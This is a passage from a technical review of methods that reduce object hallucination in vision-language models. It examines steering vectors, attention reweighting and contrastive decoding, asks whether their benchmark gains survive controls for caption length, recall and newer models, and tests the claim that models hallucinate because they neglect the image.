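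The full method with a 128-token limit and the unmodified model with a 64-token limit produce captions closer in length, averaging 43.7 and 49.5 words. Their CHAIR-S scores are 21.5% and 28.0%. This would suggest that the method improves captions beyond shortening them, although the difference is much smaller than the fall from 51.3% to 21.5% when both have a 128-token limit.

Even this estimate is uncertain because the results for different token limits are inconsistent. If a model uses greedy decoding, a higher limit can only add text to a caption, so CHAIR-S can't fall. Yet the full method scored 21.5% at 64 tokens, 23.0% at 80 and 21.5% at 128, so something besides the limit must have changed between the runs. For every version with an intervention, the 80-token results are identical to those in the main test, which probably had a limit of about 80 tokens too.

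Sandhu and colleagues included a control that most papers in this field lack. They trained a second adapter on randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer. On 200 photographs, CHAIR-S was 40.0% with the random heads, no better than the unmodified model, and 10.0% with the selected ones. The choice of heads clearly matters, but this control can't show whether that is because the selected heads help connect words to the picture or because training them is an effective way to make the model brief.

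### Reductions without shorter captions

Proponents can reply that some methods reduce hallucination without making captions shorter or less complete. The best example is MESA on Qwen-VL, which lowered CHAIR-S from 38.7% to 29.0% and CHAIR-I from 14.3% to 8.2%, while recall stayed at 72.7% and average length rose slightly, from 82.4 to 83.7. The drop in CHAIR-S amounts to 97 of 1,000 captions, far more than chance would explain. Since both versions also used greedy decoding, none of the three shortcuts accounts for this result.

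On LLaVA-1.5, MESA made captions slightly shorter and less complete, but variants of the method support the argument that length isn't responsible for the drop in hallucination. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the vector with more kinds of image corruption, caption length rose to 106.4, compared with 98.7 for the unmodified model, and CHAIR-S still fell from 48.8% to 39.2%. A version with fewer kinds of corruption had a caption length of 99.6 and a CHAIR-S of 41.4%. MESA also kept the end-of-text margin and word frequencies close to the original model's.

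MESA and VTI differ in the same way on LLaVA-1.5 in AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. Both reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination similarly, from 36.4% to 27.4% with MESA and to 28.1% with VTI. The share of real objects that the descriptions covered barely changed with MESA, from 50.9% to 50.4%, but fell to 47.6% with VTI.

MESA's advantage holds up less well with random decoding. In the five sampling experiments on LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR-S by 11 to 16 points, but captions became about 8% to 10% shorter and recall fell by 0.9 to 4.2 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose the steering strength to balance hallucination against recall on CHAIR, which may have favoured MESA in the main results. Because MESA relies on a trained network, its success is weaker evidence for methods that use no training.

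Methods that boost the influence of the image did less well in the same experiment. VAF and ICT, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues classify as attention-based, kept length and recall nearly constant but raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 48.8% to about 51%. On Qwen-VL, they lowered CHAIR-S slightly, to 36.9% and 38.1%, and CHAIR-I more clearly, from 14.3% to 10.6% and 11.4%.

Without the adapter, Sandhu and colleagues' controller hardly changes how much the model writes, so it provides another comparison at nearly equal length. It lowered CHAIR-S by 1.3 points with a 64-token limit and 2.0 with a 128-token limit. In the main test, CHAIR-S fell by 6.0 points ($p = 0.03$), but CHAIR-I fell by only 1.5, which could be chance ($p = 0.21$). Since the controller penalises all object words, even a reliable reduction at equal length could mean that the model was replacing object words with other words.

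The contrastive method PND may be another example, since Jiang and colleagues claim that it makes descriptions more detailed and reduces hallucination. But the added detail could be adjectives, and hallucination could still fall because the captions name fewer objects.

### What a fair caption test holds fixed

Both versions of the model should describe the same photographs, with the same prompt and greedy decoding. If a method needs sampling, the baseline should sample too, with the same plausibility constraint, and the test should average over several runs. The token limit should be high enough for both versions to finish, because a low limit hides differences in caption length.

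The next step is to force the baseline to write captions as short as the method's, as Sandhu and colleagues suggest. They call a length-matched comparison with human ratings the most important control missing from their study. One way to control for length is to add a constant to the baseline's end-of-text logit until the average lengths agree. Another is to compare only the first few objects that each version names, which also excludes the additional late errors that longer captions accumulate.

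Captions of equal length can still mention different numbers of objects, so the test also has to match recall. Researchers could subtract a constant from the logit of every object word in the unmodified model and increase the constant step by step. This would make the model less likely to name objects without giving it any information about the picture, much as a constant shift can change its answers to yes-or-no questions. Plotting CHAIR-I against recall for each value would show how much accuracy the model can gain just from naming fewer objects. An intervention's caption scores are evidence that it did more than suppress object words only if its CHAIR-I is lower at the same recall.

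## Whether neglect of the image is the cause

All three families assume in some form that models hallucinate because they rely too little on the image. Contrastive decoding favours words that depend on the picture, attention reweighting gives the image tokens more weight, and most steering vectors point from ungrounded text towards grounded text. If this assumption were false, a method could still lower hallucination scores, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. But its success would vary with the model and the task, and applying it more strongly could make hallucination worse. Researchers would also need a different remedy, such as helping the model choose correctly between the visual evidence it already has and its learned priors.

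A weaker assumption is that models neglect the image only at certain moments. *V-ITI* (2025) trains probes on individual attention heads to detect these moments and intervenes only then. However, its training examples of neglect come from artificial perturbations, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise the perturbation.

### When more reliance on the image increases hallucination

Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, tested the assumption by steering four models both towards and away from the image. They argue that the image competes with two things at once: the model's stored knowledge and the text in its context, which includes the user's instruction and whatever the model has written so far. A model might write "fork" because tables usually have forks, or because it has just written "a knife and a". The language prior covers both cases, but Wu, Zhang and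 Song built a separate vector for each:

- The visual fidelity vector sets the image against stored knowledge. It comes from 51 artificial pictures that contradict common sense, such as a blue banana. Each has a question with one answer that fits the picture ("blue") and one that fits common knowledge ("yellow").
- The modality reliance vector sets the image against text. It comes from 110 pictures of plain objects. In half of them the picture shows, say, an apple while the prompt mentions an orange, and in the other half the roles are reversed, so that a general preference for the word "apple" cancels out.

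For each of the 161 samples, they let the model answer and found the position just before the first token of either answer. There they calculated the model's preference for the image, which is the highest logit of any token that begins the image's answer minus the highest logit of any token that begins the other one. They also recorded $h$, the output of each layer's feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately after attention has mixed information between positions. A regression then predicts the preference from this output:

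$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_s \left(\text{pref}_s - w^{\top}h_s - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The weights $w$ are the steering vector for that layer. The full method, context-preference activation steering (CAS), adds

$$\gamma_t\,(\alpha\,v_{\text{fidelity}} + \beta\,v_{\text{reliance}})$$

to the feed-forward output in layers 11 to 14. The strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be negative, which steers the model away from the image. In captions, $\gamma_t$ is larger at positions where the unmodified model tends to hallucinate.

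The table shows the effect of each vector alone, with $\gamma_t$ fixed at 1, on descriptions of 500 MS COCO photographs. Each cell gives CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I in percent. Positive strengths steer towards the image.

| Model | Vector | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Modality reliance | Broke down | 67.8 / 19.1 | 57.6 / 17.8 | 36.6 / 12.5 | 18.8 / 9.2 |
| Shikra | Modality reliance | 68.9 / 22.3 | 65.8 / 19.9 | 61.0 / 18.6 | 55.2 / 15.9 | 44.0 / 13.6 |
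| Qwen-VL | Modality reliance | 21.0 / 7.1 | 41.0 / 12.9 | 50.8 / 15.0 | 53.8 / 16.4 | Broke down |
| InstructBLIP | Modality reliance | Broke down | 38.4 / 14.3 | 52.6 / 16.8 | 49.4 / 15.7 | 50.0 / 15.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Visual fidelity | 35.4 / 11.4 | 48.2 / 15.2 | 57.6 / 17.8 | 53.0 / 18.1 | Broke down |
| Shikra | Visual fidelity | 44.6 / 14.8 | 53.6 / 16.3 | 61.0 / 18.6 | 64.0 / 19.6 | 68.2 / 20.3 |
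| Qwen-VL | Visual fidelity | 49.8 / 15.6 | 50.6 / 15.4 | 50.8 / 15.0 | 48.2 / 14.5 | 41.8 / 13.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Visual fidelity | 32.6 / 11.3 | 40.0 / 13.3 | 52.6 / 16.8 | 58.6 / 17.8 | 59.6 / 18.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra hallucinated less when steered towards the image and away from the text, but also when steered away from the image and towards stored knowledge. Qwen-VL showed the opposite pattern. If the steering vectors do what their names suggest, relying more on the image sometimes increases hallucination, and the best direction to steer depends on the model and on whether the alternative to the image is the text or stored knowledge.

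Relying less on the image could make captions of ordinary photographs more accurate, because these photographs rarely violate common sense, unlike the pictures used to derive the visual fidelity vector. If a blurry shape on a dinner table could be either a fork or a comb, guessing a fork will usually be right. A method tuned on MS COCO could therefore lower CHAIR by making the model rely more on prior knowledge. That would weaken its grounding, and it could then do worse on a photograph of a skateboard without wheels.

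The vectors may not control what they are supposed to, though. With 51 samples and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, many directions would fit the preferences equally well. Wu, Zhang and Song do not show that adding a vector makes a model follow the image more often in new conflicts, and they do not include a random vector for comparison. In five of the eight rows of the table, opposite strengths had opposite effects, which a general disturbance would not explain. In the other three, CHAIR-S fell at both positive and negative strengths, although CHAIR-I did so only for InstructBLIP. The single-vector results also lack recall, so the lowest scores, such as 18.8% and 21.0%, may come partly from captions that name fewer objects.

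The full method combines the vectors, with strengths chosen for each model on separate photographs. To check for an effect of length, Wu, Zhang and Song also cut every caption to its first 64 tokens:

| Model | CHAIR-S, full captions | CHAIR-S, 64 tokens | CHAIR-I, 64 tokens | F1, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6 → 35.8 | 43.4 → 30.8 | 13.51 → 10.72 | 74.8 → 75.1 |
| Shikra | 61.0 → 44.0 | 41.8 → 32.0 | 14.17 → 10.43 | 70.9 → 74.1 |
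| Qwen-VL | 50.8 → 38.0 | 30.4 → 28.4 | 9.80 → 9.95 | 73.8 → 74.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6 → 36.0 | 38.6 → 28.2 | 12.76 → 9.97 | 73.3 → 73.3 |

For three of the models, a large reduction remains and F1 does not fall, so CAS does more than shorten captions. For Qwen-VL, the reduction shrinks to two points, or ten captions, which could be chance. This matters because Qwen-VL is the clearest case of a model that does better when it relies less on the image relative to the text. CAS either prevents errors late in Qwen-VL's captions or makes the captions end sooner.

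The best direction also depends on the task. LLaVA-1.5 did best on captions with a visual fidelity strength of −2, but for POPE's yes-or-no questions the researchers used +2, a strength at which its captions broke down. They suggest this is because a question, unlike a request for a caption, specifies what to look for. A greater tendency to answer "yes" would also explain the difference. On POPE's adversarial questions, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that CAS raised the rate at which LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" from 75% to 83% for objects that were present, and from 8% to 16% for objects that were absent.

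### Attention to the text already written

In *AdaIAT*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) found that a model paid less attention to both the image and the text it had already written when it hallucinated an object than when it named a real one. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 10,000 MS COCO photographs and compared 22,015 tokens for real objects with 9,473 for hallucinated ones. In the middle layers, the model typically gave each image token 1 to 1.5 times as much attention before naming a real object as before naming a hallucinated one, and each token of its earlier text 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. If hallucination came from attending to the text instead of the image, attention to the text should have been higher for hallucinated objects.

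Some of the difference for text may come from where the words appear in the output. Suppose the model always gives 30% of its attention to the text it has written. After 20 tokens, each gets an average of 1.5%, but after 60 tokens, each gets 0.5%. Hallucinated objects tend to come later, so attention per text token would be lower for them even if they were otherwise no different from real ones. The number of image tokens stays the same, which could explain why the gap is smaller for the image. Comparing real and hallucinated words at the same position would remove this effect.

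Zhong and colleagues concluded that the model should attend more to the text it has already generated. They argue that this text summarizes the parts of the picture the user asked about, in a form that a language model handles better than image tokens. When the model writes "table", the hidden state at that position contains visual information that the model can use when generating later words. Boosting attention to the image, as PAI does, takes attention away from this summary, and they blame this for PAI's repetitive captions.

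The simplest method in the AdaIAT paper applies PAI's formula to the text already generated instead of the image tokens. AdaIAT itself refines this by intervening in a layer only when attention to this text falls below a threshold halfway between the averages for hallucinated and real objects. It then multiplies each head's attention to the text by $1 + \alpha M$, where $M$ is the head's average for real objects divided by its average for hallucinated ones, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. At the recommended $\alpha = 6$, AdaIAT multiplies the text attention of a head with $M = 2$ by 13. After rescaling, a head that gave 5% of its attention to the text and 20% to the image would give about 41% to the text and 12.5% to the image.

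AdaIAT directly lowers the image's share of attention when it intervenes, yet it reduced hallucination as much as PAI. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 49.0% with greedy decoding to 31.8% with PAI and 31.4% with AdaIAT. F1 was 77.9 with greedy decoding, 77.7 with PAI and 79.4 with AdaIAT. On OpenCHAIR, a version of CHAIR that isn't limited to 80 kinds of object, the share of hallucinated objects fell from 29.2% with greedy decoding to 26.6% with PAI and 25.2% with AdaIAT.

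These results could be reconciled if both methods take attention from tokens that carry little information, such as attention sinks. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) proposes that excess attention to the system prompt leaves too little for the image and the user's text. On this view, moving attention from the system prompt to either should help. If the only problem were too little attention to the image, boosting attention to the image should work best.

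Another possibility is that both methods help visual information reach the next word, one directly from the image tokens and the other through words the model wrote while using them. If the caption already mentions a fork that isn't there, the second method could reinforce the mistake by increasing attention to the caption.

Which image tokens a model attends to also matters. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) identifies image tokens whose key vectors, which determine how much attention a token attracts, are nearly the same for every picture. Blocking these keys in the middle-to-late layers reduced hallucination in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So attending to fewer image tokens can reduce hallucination if the blocked tokens carry nothing specific to the picture.

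### Attention, encoded information and influence

Arguments about neglect often treat three things as one. For a photograph of a laid table, they are:

- Attention: the model gives a lot of weight to the patches where the cutlery is.
- Encoded information: a probe can tell from the hidden states whether there is a fork.
- Influence: removing the fork from the photograph changes the answer.

The attention a model gives an image patch can differ from that patch's effect on the answer. Visual sinks get attention but contribute little, and information from a patch can reach the answer through other tokens even if the final position gives that patch no attention. A model's answer can also contradict information it holds internally. Bendre and colleagues' probe could detect that an object was absent even when the model said it was present.

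In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B answer correctly more often when their attention is concentrated in one place. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with the number of separate areas of high attention (0.001) or with how widely attention was spread (−0.012). Neither measure shows whether attention falls on the right object, so the result doesn't rule out that attending to the right object helps.

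Probes trained to predict from a hidden state whether the model would answer an adversarial POPE question correctly had an AUC of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. Simple measures of attention scored about 0.50, or chance, for all three. A more flexible classifier with access to attention in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, but much less than the hidden state does.

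Influence was measured by hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Hiding the same number of random patches would show how much of the drop came from losing those patches in particular.

Another of their experiments shows why a probe's success is not evidence that the neurons it reads influence the answer. The probe predicted almost perfectly whether Qwen2-VL's answers were correct, but switching off the ten neurons that mattered most to the probe did not change the model's accuracy. Those neurons were not necessary for the answers, though others may have carried the same information. In LLaVA-1.5, switching off the top five lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, a difference of only four answers out of 200.

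The opposing view is that attention controls hallucination. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) changes attention to the image and to the text, measures the effect on the output, and concludes that attention is a causal mechanism. Such experiments show that changing attention can change the answer. But the paper's causal model also assumes that prior expectations affect the output only through attention, which is doubtful because the feed-forward networks also change the model's upcoming output. At the layer where visual information had its largest effect, Mann and colleagues attributed 48% to 82% of the update to these networks, depending on the model.

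### The right region and the wrong answer

Several studies have found models that attend to the right part of the image and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. In the deeper layers, models gave more attention to the marked patches than to the others, even when their answers were wrong. Across six models, a random marked patch received more attention in the best layers than a random unmarked one between 79% and 85% of the time. These figures cover all the questions, so they don't show how well the models located the evidence when they answered wrongly.

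They then darkened the parts of the picture that received little attention and had each model answer again. The method multiplies every pixel by $0.5 + 0.5\,e$, where $e$ is the smoothed attention to that spot. With greedy decoding throughout, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points over eight models. The Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, which used their own attention, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. The four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used attention from Qwen2.5-VL, so they had help from another model.

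Liu, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models find the evidence but fail to use it. The result also partly supports attention reweighting, because making the relevant region stand out improved the answers. But it contradicts the idea that the models were not already attending to that region.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to count things in altered pictures, such as the legs of a three-legged animal. It often attended to the right place and still gave the usual number. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) shows examples in which attention stays on the relevant details whether or not the answer is right. In an example from Mann and colleagues, PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused, but it wrongly denied that a dog was wearing a collar. The right answer had grown stronger in the early layers before a later layer suppressed it. These are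 selected cases, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

How a model distributes its attention across the image may be more informative than the total amount. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, agree that a model can attend strongly to the image while moving towards a wrong answer. But they found that sharp local variations in attention across the image indicate the layer where the model begins to favour that answer.

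The best evidence that misplaced attention causes errors comes from training. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) asked models to count the points where two lines cross. Before training, the image patches containing the crossings got less attention than the average patch. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 47.6% to 62.6%, and fine-tuning that also rewarded attention to the right patches raised it to 70.2%. When the model had to point to named objects in real photographs, the same reward raised accuracy from 26.3% to 35.8%. But training also made the hidden states of the relevant patches larger, so the gains could come partly from better encoded information.

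This result doesn't necessarily conflict with *Seeing but Not Believing*, which mostly used text in documents and selected the layers where attention matched the evidence best. Whether attention appears to be in the right place depends heavily on the layers and heads examined. In *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026), Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue that attention maps are often misplaced, and locate objects by comparing each image token's final hidden state with the output vector for the object's name. With a separate segmentation model to draw the outlines, this method scored 75.1% for overlap on one standard test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 74.2% for a method that uses a few selected attention heads. On another test, the attention heads did better, with 68.1% to 66.4%. So selected heads can locate objects about as well as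 the hidden states, even if average attention cannot.

Most of these studies also concern questions whose answer is visible somewhere in the picture. If a table has no fork on it, however, no single region shows that, and the model has to conclude it from the whole table. Attending to the wrong place could therefore matter more or less in object hallucination than in reading or counting.

### Editing only the relevant region

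The most direct test would use pairs of photographs that are identical except that someone has erased one object, and measure how much this changes the logit of its name:

$$E = z_{\text{fork}}(\text{fork present}) - z_{\text{fork}}(\text{fork erased}).$$

Suppose two models name a fork whenever its logit is above 2.0. The first gives "fork" a logit of 3.0 when the fork is in the photograph and 2.8 when it is erased, so $E$ is 0.2. The second gives it 7.0 and 2.8, so $E$ is 4.2. Both hallucinate the erased fork with the same logit, but only the first neglects the image. The second uses the image well but has too strong a prior for forks. Subtracting 1.0 from its logit for "fork" would correct its answer to the erased photograph and leave its answer to the original unchanged. The same subtraction would make the first model miss the real fork.

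If neglect is the cause, $E$ should be smaller on pairs where a model hallucinates than on similar pairs it answers correctly. Researchers should also edit an unrelated area of the same size as a control, because traces of the editing could change the logits. An intervention that reduces neglect should then increase $E$ on the hallucinated pairs, whereas one that only makes the model more cautious would lower both logits and leave $E$ about the same.

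Researchers could find where the information is lost by copying the hidden states of the edited patches from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Mann and colleagues suggest this kind of exchange to strengthen their own causal evidence. If the copied states change what a probe detects but not the answer, the model encodes the difference without using it. Testing for competition from text requires separate matched pairs, such as those in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), where two prompts differ only in the answer stated in the text.

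The same photographs could also show what the CAS results mean. If steering Qwen-VL towards the image increases $E$ but the model still hallucinates more, neglect of the image is not the main cause of its errors. If $E$ falls instead, the vector doesn't make the model rely more on the image, despite its name, and the main evidence against the neglect explanation no longer holds.

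## Whether the gains carry over to newer models and other tasks

Researchers developed most of these methods on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, three models from 2023, and tested them on everyday objects in MS COCO photographs. Many researchers still use these models to compare their results with earlier ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026), for example, reports POPE results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. But a method that helps these models may not help a current one, because the best intervention strength and layer differ between models, and newer models make fewer of the errors these methods target. Everyday photographs are also a lenient test, because the answer a model would expect without the image is usually right.

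### Dynamic activation steering on newer models

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* covers more models than most papers. Its method, DMAS, has several steering vectors and picks one to suit the question:

1. Take yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, AMBER and SEED, and sort them by meaning into four clusters.
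2. Run the model on each image and question, once followed by the right answer and once by a wrong one. Record the output of every attention head at the last token. The average difference within a cluster is its "truthfulness" vector.
3. Compute a separate "visual perception" vector by comparing a clean photograph, captioned with objects that are in it, with a noisy copy captioned with objects that are not.
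4. For a new question, find the cluster with the most similar questions. Add its vector and the visual one to the heads where the differences were largest.

The pair in step 3 differs in both the image and the caption, so the "visual" vector may partly encode the wording. The choice in step 4 depends only on the text of the request. If the same request is used for every photograph, as is usual with CHAIR, they all get the same vectors and the method is no longer dynamic.

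The table shows results for 500 captions per model, with models ordered by the share of objects in the unmodified model's captions that were not in the image. The four models other than LLaVA-1.5 used greedy decoding.

| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% → 30.8% | 15.2% → 11.4% |
| Mantis | 44.6% → 34.8% | 12.7% → 9.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.0% → 38.0% | 11.8% → 10.8% |
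| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4% → 43.2% | 10.0% → 9.5% |
| Idefics3 | 49.9% → 45.2% | 8.8% → 8.2% |
| InternVL3 | 28.4% → 26.4% | 7.6% → 6.9% |

DMAS lowered both scores on every model, but the three models with the lowest CHAIR-I improved on it by less than a point. The paper reports neither caption length nor recall, so the captions may also have become shorter or less complete.

It gives no confidence intervals either. The gain on Qwen2.5-VL is 21 captions, meaning that 21 more captions became error-free than acquired an error. That difference is significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 115 captions switched in total. For InternVL3, the gain is ten captions and the limit is about 26 switches, which a method that rewrites much of the text could easily exceed. Among the four newer models, only Mantis has a gain, 49 captions, that would be significant however many switched. The Idefics3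 baseline of 49.9% must contain an error or come from a different number of captions, because a single run over 500 captions can only produce multiples of 0.2%.

The gains on the four MME subtasks were also smaller on these models, at 13 to 20 points compared with 94.66 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the larger gain is measured from a weak baseline of 565.3. The same paper reports 605.0 for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, which reduces the gain to 55 points. On the newer models, three or four more correct answers could account for the whole gain.

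Reversing the DMAS vectors on Qwen-VL lowered the model's F1 score on POPE, so the direction of the vectors matters there. Most steering papers omit this test.

### SHIELD and successive Qwen models

Huang and colleagues trace hallucination to the image encoder. Their method, SHIELD, first has the unmodified model caption the image, then strengthens the image tokens that match the caption's words, up to doubling them. It then subtracts the encoder's average output for 32 images of random noise, because LLaVA-1.5 reports common objects such as chairs and cars even when the image is only noise. Finally, it alters the image so that CLIP no longer matches it well to the caption, and uses the altered version as the degraded input in VCD's formula, with $a = 2$.

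The table shows results on POPE's adversarial MS COCO questions. The last two columns follow from the reported accuracy and F1.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.9% → 82.5% | 73% → 89% | 15% → 24% |
| InstructBLIP | 75.8% → 82.2% | 79% → 83% | 27% → 19% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.2% → 84.3% | 73% → 84% | 8% → 15% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.3% → 86.1% | 80% → 81% | 10% → 9% |
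| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.6% → 86.8% | 82% → 81% | 11% → 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.2% → 87.4% | 83% → 81% | 11% → 7% |

SHIELD removed 12% to 26% of the errors of the three older models, but only 5% to 9% of those of the newer ones. It pushed LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL towards answering "yes", as VCD also did, so they affirmed many more absent objects. With SHIELD, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL affirmed fewer absent objects and recognised slightly fewer present ones. The gains on these newer models are smaller but closer to what a hallucination method should achieve.

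Some of the improvement may still come from SHIELD's strict plausibility threshold, which removes any answer with a probability below 26% when there are two possible answers. If the unmodified newer models sampled freely, as the older ones did, the threshold could account for much of a one-point gain.

### Whether gains shrink as models improve

Both methods gained less on newer models. So did Revis, which cut CHAIR-S by 24 points on LLaVA-1.5 but by 2 to 7 points on six later models. On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, VCD improved captions no more than its plausibility constraint did alone.

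One explanation is that better models leave fewer errors to correct, and perhaps harder ones. Another is that researchers designed the methods around LLaVA-1.5 and tuned them less carefully for other models. DMAS gained much less on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 than on the 7-billion one, which fits either explanation. SHIELD gained 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2 points on the newer Qwen models, so its gains did not keep shrinking within that group. But one point is only 30 of 3,000 answers, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so these figures can't establish a trend. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to tune a method equally thoroughly on each model and compare the share of errors it removes.

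### Pictures that contradict expectation

A model can correctly say how many heads an ordinary dog has either by looking at the photograph or by assuming that dogs have one. If the dog in the picture has two heads, the language prior gives the wrong answer, so pictures like this test most directly whether a method makes the model rely on the image.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested five models from 2025 on animals with an extra leg, such as a three-legged bird. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Thin legs may explain some errors, since accuracy was 1.01% for birds and higher for mammals. But if the models only had trouble seeing the legs, their mistakes would probably be more varied.

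*When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026) tested a method from each of the three families on such pictures, using CDH-Bench. The benchmark has 300 pairs of pictures, and each pair shares one question, such as how many heads the dog has. One picture in each pair is ordinary, and the other contradicts expectations in a count, an attribute or a relation between objects. The pairs show whether a method that corrects answers about unusual pictures also makes answers about ordinary ones worse.

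The methods tested on Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B included VCD, PAI and Revis. None of the existing methods worked consistently. Depending on the model and question format, some corrected few answers about the unusual pictures, while others made those answers worse or turned a notable number of correct answers about the ordinary pictures into wrong ones. NoLan, which subtracts the predictions the model makes without an image, was the most successful.

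This is poor evidence of transfer, because the test consists of the errors these methods are meant to correct. However, Chen, Hu and Luo were promoting their own method. *CounterCount* (2026) introduces a rival benchmark for counting things like ears and wheels. It also criticises CDH-Bench for including few counting pairs and some ambiguous pictures, which can make a correct method look ineffective.

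Chen, Hu and Luo found a reason to keep subtraction in some form. When a model answered wrongly about an unusual picture, it usually gave the answer it preferred without an image. A run without an image can therefore favour the mistaken answer, as contrastive decoding requires. Their method, selective prior calibration (SPC), scores each possible answer $y$ with and without the image, centres both sets of scores on zero, and computes

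$$s_C(y) = s_I(y) - \lambda\,s_P(y),$$

where $s_I$ is the score with the image and $s_P$ the score without it.

Suppose the possible answers are "one" and "two" heads, and without an image the model scores them 0.8 and −0.8. For the two-headed dog, the scores with the image are 0.2 and −0.2, so the model wrongly answers "one". Subtracting half of the no-image scores ($\lambda = 0.5$) gives −0.2 and 0.2, which corrects the answer. For a clear photograph of an ordinary dog, the same subtraction changes scores of 1.5 and −1.5 to 1.1 and −1.1, and the model still correctly answers "one". But a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog might also give 0.2 and −0.2, and the subtraction would then change the correct answer to "two".

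To avoid this, SPC learns when to subtract. It sets $\lambda$ from 13 features of the scores, such as how far the top answer leads, and changes the answer only if the new one has a large enough lead and the scores meet other conditions. It learned these settings from 70 pairs and was tested on the other 230. On multiple-choice questions about the unusual pictures, SPC corrected 21 of Qwen3-VL's answers and made 3 correct ones wrong, a gain of 7.8 points. For LLaVA-1.6, it corrected 17 and made 1 wrong, a gain of 7.0 points. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures changed by 0.4 points or less.

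These results are the best evidence that subtracting a prior can help on pictures that contradict expectations, even with a recent model. Scoring the answers without subtracting the prior lowered accuracy on these pictures, so the switch to scoring doesn't explain the gain. But SPC learns from labelled examples of this kind of conflict between picture and expectation, and it needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't write captions.

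*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) uses unusual pictures to build steering vectors. It shows the model a blue strawberry and asks either what colour this strawberry is or what colour most strawberries are. The difference between the hidden states for the two questions gives a vector that points from stored knowledge towards the picture, or the reverse. Both questions use the same image, so the vector can't contain a general reaction to noise or masking, but it may still encode the difference between asking about one object and asking about a whole class.

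Another approach uses a matched picture or video as the degraded input. *CCTVBench* (2026) pairs traffic videos of the same scene that require different answers, and contrasts each video with its partner. The partner is close to ideal for subtraction because it shares most of the scene but differs in the relevant event. However, a user would rarely have such a video, and choosing one requires already knowing what might be wrong with the answer.

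### Counting, position, text and arithmetic

Gains on object presence do not carry over evenly to other skills. The table shows SHIELD's scores on MME subtasks with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Subtask | Unmodified | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 124.7 | 141.7 |
| Position | 114.0 | 148.3 |
| Text in images | 92.0 | 135.0 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 106.4 | 122.9 |
| Arithmetic | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| Translation | 95.5 | 82.5 |
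| Code | 78.5 | 75.0 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the contrast limits the model's use of its language knowledge, which would explain why arithmetic and translation got worse. Some of the gains are doubtful because the baseline used sampling. In the DMAS paper, unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding scored 153.3 on counting, higher than SHIELD. The gain on position is more convincing, because the unmodified model scored 113.3 even with greedy decoding. DMAS also raised position to 133.3, but it raised counting only to 158.3.

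SHIELD's results on MMHal-Bench were also mixed. GPT-4's rating of answers about relations between objects rose from 1.67 to 2.83, while its rating of answers about attributes fell from 2.75 to 2.42. PAI, by contrast, had improved answers about attributes but not spatial relations. The SHIELD ratings are all multiples of a twelfth, which suggests that each category has only 12 questions, so a few answers could explain either change.

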